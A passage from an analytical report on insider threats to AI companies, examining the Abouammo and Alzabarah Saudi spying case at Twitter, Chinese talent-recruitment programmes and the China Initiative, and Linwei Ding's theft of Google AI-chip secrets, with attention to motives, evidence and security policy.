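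Finally, the formula assumes that an offer of money always makes a sale more attractive, but such an offer would insult many people. If a stranger offers $1.3 million to a researcher who thinks of herself as loyal, or who joined her company for its mission, she may report the offer without considering the odds, and a larger one might only alarm her more. Williams's case doesn't test this, because he went looking for a buyer himself, and by then he had presumably got over any objection to being paid.

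### How far wealth protects

The case is strong evidence that a high salary doesn't make people safe from temptation. It is less direct evidence about people with great wealth, because Williams, though very well paid, supported a family on one income, and nobody has shown that he had millions in savings or shares. An AI researcher who has already sold $8 million of stock has less use for another $1.3 million than Williams did. The calculation doesn't account for this, because it values money equally at every level of wealth.

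Wealth probably protects such a researcher against a modest cash offer from a stranger, and unvested shares add to that protection until they vest. Wealth protects less well against an offer that grows with the value of the secret, and hardly at all if the researcher believes nobody will find out. It also gives a security department little reason to relax its controls on senior staff, given that Trenchant's inquiry reported to Williams, who had stolen the code.

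## Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees

In 2014 and 2015, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince, sought out and cultivated two employees of Twitter (now X) who could see private details of users' accounts. Peter Williams, by contrast, went looking for a buyer himself. A jury later convicted one of the Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. The other, Ali Alzabarah, fled to Saudi Arabia in December 2015 and has never stood trial.

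The evidence about the two men therefore carries different weight. Edward Chen, the trial judge, summarised the case against Abouammo in an order that appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). Most of what is public about Alzabarah comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), an FBI agent's sworn statement. Its claims are allegations, though many are based on phone records, computer logs and Alzabarah's own notes.

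### From an office tour to a watch

Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with celebrities, journalists and officials in the Middle East and North Africa. Half of the region's users were in Saudi Arabia, so helping influential Saudis was part of his job. In April 2014, a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news presenter's account as genuine. Abouammo took on the request and invited the firm to send other requests concerning the Saudi government.

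That June Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. The group included Bader Binasaker, who ran MiSK, the prince's charitable foundation. Binasaker asked the same day about verifying the prince's account, and afterwards emailed Abouammo photographs of the two of them. In November Ahmed Almutairi, the head of a Saudi social media company, asked Abouammo for an urgent meeting and introduced himself as an adviser to a very senior member of the royal family.

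On 5 December Binasaker travelled from Paris to London to see Abouammo, who was there for a Twitter conference. He gave Abouammo a Hublot watch worth about $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption. A week later Abouammo looked up the email address behind the account. In January Binasaker sent him a file on the account, with a note that included the words "as we discussed in london". In February he wired $100,000 to a new bank account in Beirut in the name of Abouammo's father. He paid the same amount twice more after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015.

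The Saudi side initiated contact, but it is hard to say when ordinary lobbying became recruitment. Wu alleges that Binasaker was cultivating Twitter staff to get private data. The tour, the photographs and the private meeting fit the early stages of the recruitment cycle, but also fit a client getting to know a helpful contact. The watch and the discussion of @mujtahidd are the first clear signs of something other than an ordinary client relationship.

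### A job search that led to the royal court

Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen who came to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship. He worked at Twitter as a site reliability engineer, helping to keep the service running. According to evidence at Abouammo's trial, Abouammo knew that Alzabarah was looking for work in Saudi Arabia and introduced him to Binasaker. In February 2015 Almutairi phoned Alzabarah, received his CV and had dinner with him. Almutairi then posted a photograph of them both, commenting that Alzabarah was the only Saudi at Twitter.

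In May, Binasaker came to Washington with an official delegation. Alzabarah told his wife that the director of the prince's private office wanted to meet him "wherever he is right now". He flew across the country the next day, spent less than twelve hours in the Washington area and flew home. He was looking up private data within a week.

| | Abouammo | Alzabarah |
|---|---|---|
| What he could see | Users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can indicate where someone is connecting from | The same, and more |
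| What he looked up | @mujtahidd on seven days between December 2014 and February 2015; the email address of @HSANATT, another critical account | Allegedly more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, including @mujtahidd on at least nine days |
| What he received | The watch and $300,000 | No recorded payment; work at the prince's foundation after he fled |

Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between Abouammo and Binasaker, and Chen acknowledged there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed anything on. His lawyers argued that he had opened the accounts as part of his job, and that the internal tool displayed private details whether or not he wanted them. The jury inferred from the timing of the calls, lookups and payments that he had passed information on.

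The evidence that Alzabarah's information reached Binasaker is more direct. On 6 June 2015, according to Wu, Alzabarah looked up four accounts within half an hour. About five hours later, Binasaker saved a note about the same four users in his own email account. The note gave the time one of them had last logged in, earlier that day. Twitter sometimes released data to governments in emergencies, but it had no record of a Saudi request about two of the four users. On 14 June, Alzabarah allegedly looked up about 5,500 accounts.

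### The people behind the accounts

The harm to particular users is harder to trace than the lookups. Alzabarah allegedly opened @mujtahidd on 27 and 28 September 2015, and on the 28th its owner reported that someone had hacked it. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that he supplied what the hackers needed. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident, sued Twitter, alleging that Saudi agents on its staff had accessed his account and that the kingdom had used the information to harass him. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024) reports that judges dismissed the suit because he had filed it too late.

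At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified about her brother, a Red Cross worker in Saudi Arabia who had mocked the government on Twitter. She said the authorities had detained him because of his account and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks, and that he had since disappeared. The appeals court repeated her testimony in its opinion (reproduced in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo*), but did not link the brother's arrest to anything Abouammo had looked up. Her account shows what could happen to critics whose identities were exposed, which is probably why prosecutors wanted the judge to hear it.

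### Gifts, rank and friendliness

Reciprocation is the best supported of Burkett's six principles in this case. Abouammo told the FBI that Saudis were extravagant with gifts but expected something in return, so he evidently understood that the watch came with an obligation. He opened the @mujtahidd account on seven days, five of them before the first $100,000 arrived. The money could have prompted those earlier lookups only if Binasaker had already promised it.

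Abouammo's lawyer told the jury that such sums were "pocket change" in a culture known for generosity, according to Al-Monitor (2022). The defence also pointed to a woman at a Saudi-American business council who had received $20,000 from Binasaker. Chen was not persuaded, because she had received the money on becoming an American citizen, which he considered an obvious and valid reason for a gift. The argument failed as a defence, but it may help to explain why the approach worked. Where people exchange lavish presents openly, someone can accept one without admitting to himself that it is a bribe. What Abouammo did with the watch counts against this interpretation. Three weeks after receiving it, he was trying to sell it and telling potential buyers that he had bought it himself, so he seems to have valued it mainly as money.

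Abouammo may also have been deferring to authority. Binasaker could speak for a prince whose father became king in January 2015, and Abouammo told colleagues that he was working with "His Majesty's team". But this is a guess, as he may only have enjoyed mentioning the connection. He later said that he had left Twitter partly because of "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts. However, he said this in an interview in which he also lied about the watch, calling it cheap and worth $500. He also continued to take Binasaker's money after leaving, and to ask him whether he needed anything from Twitter.

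The evidence for liking is the weakest. The two men called each other "brother", and Abouammo once wrote that together they would "delete evil". But Arabic speakers often use "brother" as a courtesy, and people tend to be warm towards someone who is paying them. The dinner and the photograph may have flattered Alzabarah, but nothing he wrote suggests that he acted out of affection for Almutairi.

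### What Alzabarah wanted

FBI agents found several notes in Alzabarah's Apple account. In one from June 2015, he drafted a question to Binasaker about a reward the Saudi government had announced: "Do you think it applies to us?" An American news outlet had just reported that the kingdom was offering $1.9 million for information that would prevent terrorist attacks.

He wrote the longest note in July, during a visit to Saudi Arabia. In it he complained that others had taken credit for his work. He wanted a permanent position that would secure his family's future, and leadership training at Binasaker's foundation. He had also expected help with a matter concerning his father, which he thought a phone call to the right man would solve. The issue, he wrote, was "not purely financial" but also one of honour and credit. In November, after a promotion at Twitter, he drafted a message thanking Binasaker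 for his support. He said he was happier about their work together than about the promotion, and that he would not announce the promotion on Twitter without Binasaker's permission.

These notes are better evidence of motive than most spies leave, because he wrote them at the time and not to persuade a court. But the FBI used preliminary translations, it is unclear whether he sent any of the notes, and no defence lawyer has had the chance to challenge them.

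Money is the best-supported motive for Abouammo. He put some of the payments towards a home in Seattle. According to The Post Millennial, his lawyers said he had been struggling to pay for upheavals in his sister's life, so financial need may have been part of his motive. There is little sign that he felt loyalty to Saudi Arabia.

Alzabarah's motives are harder to separate. He may have felt that he was serving his country, and even protecting it, since one account he looked up had posted pictures of a homemade bomb. But protecting the country can't explain his interest in @mujtahidd, because the Saudi authorities made no emergency request about that account while he was opening it. He plainly hoped for money as well. The prince's circle could offer him a reward, a career and thanks for patriotic service all at once, so he never had to make a choice that would have shown which mattered most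 to him. Ambition for a career at home is slightly more likely to have been his main motive, because he was looking for a Saudi job before anyone is known to have asked him for data.

Officials could also have used his father's problem to coerce him, by refusing to help unless he cooperated. Nothing in the notes suggests that anyone threatened him. He was annoyed that officials had not done him the favour.

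### The verdict and the appeals

In August 2022 the jury found Abouammo guilty on six of eleven counts: acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of fraud, two of money laundering and one of falsifying a record. The falsified record was an invoice for consulting work, which he created upstairs at his Seattle home in 2018 while FBI agents waited below for proof that a payment from Binasaker was legitimate. Chen called the conspiracy verdict "somewhat of a close call", because Abouammo might have introduced Alzabarah to the Saudis simply to help him find a job.

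That December Chen sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison, though prosecutors had requested 87, and ordered him to give up $242,000, which Law & Crime describes as the value of the watch and cash he took as bribes. In December 2024 an appeals court upheld the convictions but cancelled the sentence because Chen had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, lists a new sentencing hearing for June 2025 but gives no result.

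On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Ahmad Abouammo's conviction for falsifying the invoice. It ruled that prosecutors should have tried that charge in Seattle, where he made the document, and not in California (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). The justices had agreed to consider only where the charge should be tried, so the ruling did not affect his convictions for acting as a Saudi agent, fraud and money laundering.

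### What carries over to AI companies

Neither man was senior, and neither needed private user data for his work. Alzabarah may have kept access that Twitter had granted under older rules. His lookups left records in Twitter's systems, yet the company did not confront him until nearly six months after the day he allegedly opened 5,500 accounts. AI companies also employ partnership managers and engineers who keep servers running, and their users may tell a chatbot far more than they would post in public. A government hunting its critics might want those conversations more than it wants model weights. The conversations would also be easier to pass on, since an insider can read a name or a few sentences over the phone, while a leading model's weights fill enormous files.

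Binasaker's $300,000 would matter little to an AI engineer with $10 million in shares. What Alzabarah asked for might still matter, because a fortune made in America can't buy honour in the engineer's home country or get an official there to help with a father's problem. Alzabarah's promotion didn't make him less interested in these things, since he wrote his warmest message to Binasaker just after it. However, neither Twitter employee is known to have been rich, so the case can only suggest how a wealthy employee would respond to such an offer.

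The case gives companies no reason to suspect staff because of where they were born. The man the jury convicted was American, and many of the people at risk were Saudis. Plenty of employees working abroad look for jobs in their home countries, and very few are asked to spy. Limiting what each employee could look up would have hindered both men without singling out either. The case is also not evidence about the separate allegations that arose at OpenAI in 2026.

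Alzabarah's last day in California shows how dependence on a work visa can push someone who has been caught towards a foreign government. Twitter suspended him on 2 December 2015, and he phoned Almutairi within minutes of leaving the office. He worried about his company-sponsored visa and told a manager at his apartment building that he might be deported. After midnight he spoke to the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles, and at about seven that morning he boarded a plane with his wife and daughter. Within a month, according to Wu, he was using an email address at the foundation and working for Binasaker on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

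## China's talent programmes and the appeal to national loyalty

Ali Alzabarah was looking for a job in Saudi Arabia before, by the FBI's account, he began looking up private data for a Saudi official. Many scientists working abroad would also like to go home one day, and a government can offer them a way back without asking for secrets. China makes such offers through talent programmes, which recruit scientists and engineers from abroad with money, posts and honours. The offers appeal to several MICE motives at once, but most people who accept one are only changing jobs.

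### From the Thousand Talents Plan to Qiming

The Chinese Communist Party set up the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 and ran it through its Organization Department, which controls senior appointments across the Chinese state. By 2015 the plan had attracted 5,208 people from overseas, according to a ministry figure that Khang (2025), of the American security firm Strider, quoted to a US congressional commission. The ministry stopped publishing totals around 2017. The plan was the best known of many such programmes. The *Chinese Talent Program Tracker*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists 43 at the national level, and the center's researchers know of more than 200 others below it.

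At first the Thousand Talents Plan offered only full-time posts. The government expected the Party to mobilise enough people to return, according to the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), but it added part-time posts once it saw that scientists preferred them. A part-time recruit could keep a chair at an American university and run a second laboratory in China during the summer. This made the offer much easier to accept, but it also meant that two employers had competing claims on the recruit's time and ideas.

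China stopped promoting the plan in 2018, while American authorities were investigating scientists who had joined it. Two years later it quietly revived the plan under other names, according to Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023), which draws on more than 500 government documents and three people with knowledge of the matter. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the main replacement, Qiming ("Enlightenment"), which recruits in sensitive fields such as semiconductors and, unlike its predecessor, does not publicise the people it selects. The secrecy may be meant to protect recruits from American investigators, but it also makes it harder for employers to check what an employee has joined and for honest recruits to show that their arrangement is harmless.

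Newer schemes are more open. On 1 October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which young foreigners with a background in science or technology can apply for without a job offer from a Chinese employer. Because China does not recognise dual nationality, "foreigners" includes people born in China who have become American citizens. According to Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Beijing's city government has also proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" to attract 1,000 leading scientists in AI and other fields, mainly from the United States and Europe. Strider sells advice to organisations worried about this kind of recruitment, so it has an interest in making the plans sound formidable.

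### Money, a laboratory and a title

Qiming typically pays a signing bonus of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and helps with buying a home, according to Reuters. This is a very large sum for a university researcher, but less than half of an average year's share awards for an engineer at OpenAI. Local programmes can offer much more. The city of Wenzhou will invest up to 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in each expert it recruits through the Kunpeng Plan, a scheme run by Zhejiang province. That sum includes start-up funding, housing and a personal reward, so most of it may go on the expert's work.

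Recruiters find candidates in fairly ordinary ways, through online advertisements and paid referrals. Reuters found more than a dozen advertisements for Qiming on LinkedIn and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. One recruiter wanted people under 40 with a doctorate from a well-known university and experience overseas. A headhunting firm in Hangzhou promised researchers rewards of up to 15 million yuan, and offered "diamonds, bags, cars, and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. Employers in Huzhou, also in Zhejiang province, could earn up to 1.5 million yuan for each candidate they recommended whom Qiming accepted. An AI researcher might therefore hear about a programme from a former classmate who would be rewarded if the researcher were accepted.

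Some officials visit candidates in person. In 2018, a delegation from Hangzhou visited Han Bicheng, a Harvard doctoral student working on devices that connect brains to computers, in a basement office in Boston. Months later, he moved his technology and his team to Hangzhou. Xinhua's *Going home, young sci-tech returnees plug into China's innovation drive* (2026) also reports that no other group had travelled so far to speak to him. Xinhua is a state news agency and uses his story as social proof to encourage others. The detail about the journey is still plausible, and an ambitious student might well have valued the attention as much as the support that followed.

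Chinese leaders' speeches put more weight on loyalty than job advertisements do. In 2013 Xi Jinping told returned students that the country would welcome those who came home and would help those who stayed abroad to serve it in other ways. By this account, a scientist can be patriotic and still have a career in America. Job advertisements concentrate on terms, apparently because recruiters don't expect patriotism to be enough. Wuhan University recently invited "talents from all over the world to apply" for professorships, according to KEYT, an American broadcaster. The university promised to match national grants of up to 3 million yuan, and its best-funded fields included AI and robotics.

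### Where the law draws the line

In guidance for researchers in August 2025, the US government said that working in a foreign talent programme "is not illegal" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It warned that participants could still break laws, including those on export controls and economic espionage, and listed AI specialists among the people these programmes seek out.

Suppose a researcher at an American AI company accepts a professorship in Shanghai. If she resigns, returns her laptop and takes no files, taking the job is not a crime. If she keeps her American job and secretly takes the Shanghai post too, she probably breaks her contract. If she also holds a US government grant and lies about the second post, she may commit a federal crime even if she passes on no secrets. If she copies her employer's model weights before she leaves, she commits trade-secret theft, or economic espionage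 if she means to help a foreign government. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who applied to a talent programme, was charged with both.

Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, even if they contribute only their own skill. A law passed the same year bars US agencies from funding projects whose key researchers belong to talent programmes that the law classes as "malign", for instance because the contract requires members to hide their membership.

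In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of tax offences and of lying to federal investigators about his Thousand Talents Plan contract with a university in Wuhan. Holding the post was legal, and prosecutors never accused him of passing secrets. He was born in the United States and has no Chinese ancestry, so the appeal to national loyalty did not apply to him. In a video shown to jurors, he told FBI agents that every scientist wants to win a Nobel Prize.

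Knowledge that researchers carry in their heads is harder to regulate than the files they copy. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* quotes Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, on the "tacit knowledge" that moves with a researcher, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking. A former employee is not allowed to reveal a specific secret training method from memory, but can use general skill and judgement anywhere. A country that hires enough experienced people can therefore gain a great deal without recruiting spies.

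### Who accepts the offers

The best evidence on who accepts such offers comes from the Young Thousand Talents programme, which China created in 2010 for scientists under 40. Recruits received a one-off tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (about £60,600) and start-up grants of 1 to 3 million yuan. In a *Science* paper, Yanbo Wang, Dongbo Shi and a colleague studied researchers who received offers in the programme's first four rounds, starting in 2011. According to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists*, 339 had accepted places in China and 73 had declined and stayed overseas. The 73 are a better comparison group than scientists in general because the programme had judged them good enough too.

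*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (2023) found that recruits were generally strong researchers but, as a group, had not been in the most productive category before they returned. Afterwards they published more, in journals of every quality. The gain came mainly in papers on which they were the last author, usually the head of the laboratory's position. Wang and Shi attribute it to larger teams and more funding.

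This suggests that young scientists who don't yet have their own laboratories have the most to gain from moving, and that stars with secure posts abroad have less reason to go. But the scientists chose whether to move, and those who expected to do well in China had the most reason to accept, so the programme may have contributed less to their later output than the comparison implies. The offers also date from a time when China had few places to work on the most advanced AI.

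*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) started from a sample of 675 authors with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, exactly 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions that year. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

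With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. Even so, most of this group remained through six years of worsening relations, a pandemic and a Chinese recruitment drive. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who took doctorates in America stayed there long term, and the new figure is close to that.

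Of the ten who left, two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the best whose weights anyone can download. One capable person may therefore help a rival more than many stolen files, though Yang also needed Chinese investors, engineers and chips.

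Fewer young researchers may now come to America. Chinese institutions' share of the sampled NeurIPS authors rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Researchers who spend their whole careers in China never see an American lab's secrets, so this trend may strengthen Chinese AI without increasing the risk from insiders.

Many people who look into the programmes never move. Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang, reported in 2022 that it had more than 200 applicants, mainly for Qiming, but that only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come back. Two people told Reuters that some scientists feared losing international opportunities or becoming targets of an American investigation if they joined. They said Chinese chip companies sometimes offered these scientists roles in their overseas operations instead. One of the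 two thought it was safer to keep ties both inside and outside China.

### Song-Chun Zhu's reasons

Song-Chun Zhu, an expert in computer vision, earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and joined the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2002. He joined a Chinese talent programme in 2010, according to McKenzie (2024), but stayed in California until September 2020, when he moved to Peking University to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).

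When Zhu Songchun first explained his move in public, he said that he had friends at both Peking and Tsinghua universities, and that Peking's strength in the humanities and social sciences had attracted him because AI could not be separated from philosophy (Peking University, *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun return to China from US*, 2020). This explanation had little to do with China's national interest. It shows why he preferred one Chinese university to another, but hardly explains why he left America.

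In 2021 he told Peking University, in *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*, that he had designed a new curriculum for AI students since his return. He had also drawn up a research plan and begun setting up BIGAI, with strong support from the science ministry and Beijing's leaders. By then he was also calling general AI a "main battlefield" in international competition that China had to contest. The university placed his answers among quotations from Xi Jinping about national rejuvenation.

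By January 2025 Zhu was a member of China's national political advisory body. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reports that Zhu argued that other countries had passively accepted an American story that only vast amounts of data and computing power could produce general AI. Zhu called for "independence of thought" and said China's responsibility was to "create world-class technology through Chinese thought".

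Zhu's national feeling is hard to separate from his scientific disagreements. He favours systems that learn from small amounts of data and can carry out many tasks, so when he argued for Chinese independence, he was also arguing for his own research. His patriotic language became more prominent after he returned and took on public roles in which people expect it. He may have felt the same way in 2020 but kept it to himself while he still had ties to an American university. There is stronger evidence that he wanted to build an institution, because he began doing so within months of arriving. A government that offers a building, staff and students can appeal to both that wish and patriotism.

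More recent returnees also talk mainly about their work. Su Hao left the University of California, San Diego, for Fudan University in Shanghai in April 2026. He told Fudan's newspaper that he and the university both wanted to build AI that can act in the physical world (Yin and Ge, 2026). He also praised Fudan's mathematics and physics and the industry around Shanghai, and he will lead a new institute there. Guo-Jun Qi, who moved to Westlake University in Hangzhou after a decade in America, said he wanted to "pursue something I truly wanted to do" (Xin, *AI expert Guo-Jun Qi leaves US for China*). Scientists rarely tell a new employer's newspaper that they moved for money or were unhappy in their last job. But none of these accounts involves stolen material, and all are consistent with an ordinary change of job.

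### The China Initiative and its effect on scientists

Suspicion in the United States has given some scientists another reason to leave. In November 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and related offences. It led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Many cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than the transfer of secrets. Several failed, including those against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anming Hu, an engineer in Tennessee. The department ended the initiative on 23 February 2022.

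Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, used the addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers to trace when scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions. Departures rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy. The rest went elsewhere, so a wish to serve China can't explain all the departures. The China Initiative can't explain them all either, because the pandemic and the growth of Chinese research took place in the same years.

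Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt unsafe | 72% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoided applying for federal grants | 45% |
| Felt unwelcome | Over a third |

The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, according to Xinhua (2023). Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen during that period, so the initiative was much in the news when people responded. People who felt threatened may also have been more likely to reply. And considering a move is very different from making one, as Sheehan and Zhuang's figures show.

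AI researchers may have felt the pressure less than other scientists, because many could move to companies, where they no longer needed federal grants. Sheehan and Zhuang found that many in their sample had done so. Chinese engineers also told them about US customs officers searching and confiscating phones and computers, so working in industry did not remove the pressure entirely.

### The case for scrutiny and its cost

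American security officials have serious reasons for concern. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau had more than a thousand investigations into actual or attempted theft of American technology with links to China. Dean Boyd, a spokesman for the US government's counterintelligence centre, told Reuters that acquiring top Western talent is "often just as good as acquiring the technology itself". Officials also point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and often beneficial but argues that China uses it as part of a wider espionage system.

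These arguments justify protecting secrets and checking for undisclosed employers, but they provide much weaker support for suspecting people because of their origin. Being investigated doesn't prove guilt, and the 2017 law is evidence of what a government might demand, not of how anyone would respond. Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that four years of the initiative had produced very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. This suggests that investigators spent much of their effort on the wrong people. It doesn't show that such theft is rare, because universities publish most of what they discover and companies do not.

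Suspicion can also weaken security. Suppose an AI lab employs 500 researchers born in China and one of them plans to steal its training methods. If the lab restricts all 500, it may stop the thief, but it also tells 499 loyal people that it distrusts them. If ten of them leave for Chinese competitors as a result, they can lawfully take years of experience with them, which may help the competitors more than the stolen methods would have. The real numbers are unknown, but access limits that apply to every employee would not give loyal researchers this reason to leave.

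Simon (2026) similarly argues in a brief for the Quincy Institute that restrictions on Chinese students and researchers weaken American science more than they harm China. The institute generally favours a less confrontational foreign policy, and harm of this kind is difficult to measure. The effect on an individual is easier to imagine. A recruiter who says "they will never trust you there" is guessing about most employers, but is right about those who treat Chinese-born staff as suspects. Chinese state media can use evidence of such treatment, and Xinhua reported the survey by Xie and colleagues two days after it appeared. However, the survey covered fear, grants and leaving rather than spying, and there is no good evidence that resentment of American suspicion has led many people to spy.

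Rules about conduct avoid much of this problem. Universities and companies can require everyone to declare second jobs, foreign contracts and outside funding, and check the declarations regardless of where people were born. Such a check might have found Lieber's contracts, while a search for people with family ties to China would have missed him. In 2025, after his conviction had ended his career at Harvard, he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

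## Linwei Ding: theft at Google without proof of a state motive

Linwei Ding applied to a Chinese talent programme in December 2023, about a year and a half after he began copying Google's secrets, so the programme is unlikely to be why he took them. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. That August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand. Accounts written before then, including the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, often call this a proven case of spying for China and are now out of date.

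### A job search and a thousand files

Ding was born in China, earned his first degree in Dalian and moved to California at 23. Google hired him in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The Wire China, which gives the fullest account of the trial, describes a settled life in which he had a townhouse and a young child and was on track to become a permanent resident.

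In August 2020 he began exchanging messages with Julian Li, a headhunter in China. Li introduced him to six Chinese companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience developing GPUs, the chips that most companies use to train AI. Another worried that Google's engineers might struggle elsewhere because its in-house systems were so unusual. In April 2022, Li passed on an invitation from Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, who was looking for a chief technology officer.

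Ding spoke to Yuan in May 2022. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files to a personal account. He had copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs. A member of Google's security team testified that this method removed details that the company's monitoring software relied on. By spring 2023 Ding had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors identified 105 of them as trade secrets, covering Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

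According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Yuan offered Ding the job in June 2022 at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, with a bonus and shares. Ding accepted. In August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding put him off, explaining that the documents were confidential but that an engineer's knowledge no longer was after he left the job. Ding was copying the documents even though he evidently understood this distinction.

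Ding spent that winter in China helping Yuan look for investors. They named their project Zhisuan ("smart computing"). None of the three big investment firms they met put money in, and Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023. By 30 May he was running Zhisuan as his own company and had applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese incubator that gives start-ups money and introductions in return for shares.

Prosecutors said Ding lied to get into MiraclePlus. He sent it a video in which he presented Google's technology as his own. He also listed as a referee a Google vice-president he had never met, and gave an email address that he controlled. When MiraclePlus asked to phone the referee, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

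In November 2023 Ding told investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build computing platforms on this scale, and that he was one of them. He was still a Google employee, and his former intern was swiping Ding's badge in California so that Ding would seem to be at work. In December he assured a Google investigator in writing that he had deleted all confidential material. Late that month someone told Google about the Beijing presentation. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

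### The prosecution's evidence of intent

For the espionage charges, prosecutors also had to show that when Ding copied the files, he intended or knew that the Chinese state would benefit. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charges could not apply to him because no government had sponsored the theft or received any secrets. Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Allows Case Against Ex-Google Engineer Accused of AI Espionage to Proceed* (2025). Someone who acts alone can commit economic espionage, and can be guilty even if he is caught before he hands anything over.

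Most of the evidence about his dealings with the Chinese state came from the last months of 2023:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 to April 2023 | Ding copies the trade secrets (the dates in all 14 charges) |
| Early November 2023 | He discusses investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and meets officials of a development zone in Chongqing |
| 17 November 2023 | He sends colleagues a presentation for investors that cites government policies on AI |
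| Late November 2023 | He lists a state-owned supercomputer company and a ministry's think tank as prospective customers |
| December 2023 | He applies to the talent programme in Shanghai |
| 14 December 2023 | An internal Zhisuan memo sets out plans to serve government agencies and universities |

In the talent-programme application, Ding wrote that his product would give China "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". Casey Boome, a prosecutor, told the jury that Ding's crime was stealing Google's technology and then offering to help a foreign government build it, not wanting to help China succeed.

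Ding's lawyers said that the files were personal notes and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent them to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. The lawyers also argued that many of the documents were not secret, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding had taken notes since his first day at Google, but he began uploading them in bulk only after three years, when he had the prospect of a new job. That timing is hard to explain as an innocent habit. The jury convicted him on every count after about three hours.

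### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Chhabria already doubted the state motive when he let the espionage charges go ahead in 2025. He relied on evidence that Ding had wanted government-linked customers, but called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit China "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing".

This distinction alone would not have cleared Ding, because the law covers knowing that a foreign government will benefit as well as intending it. Suppose an American builder steals a rival's designs to win the contract for a state hospital abroad. He cares only about the contract, but the law covers him because he knows that a foreign government will benefit. If, while copying the files, Ding had planned to sell to state bodies, he could have been guilty for the same reason, even if his aims were selfish.

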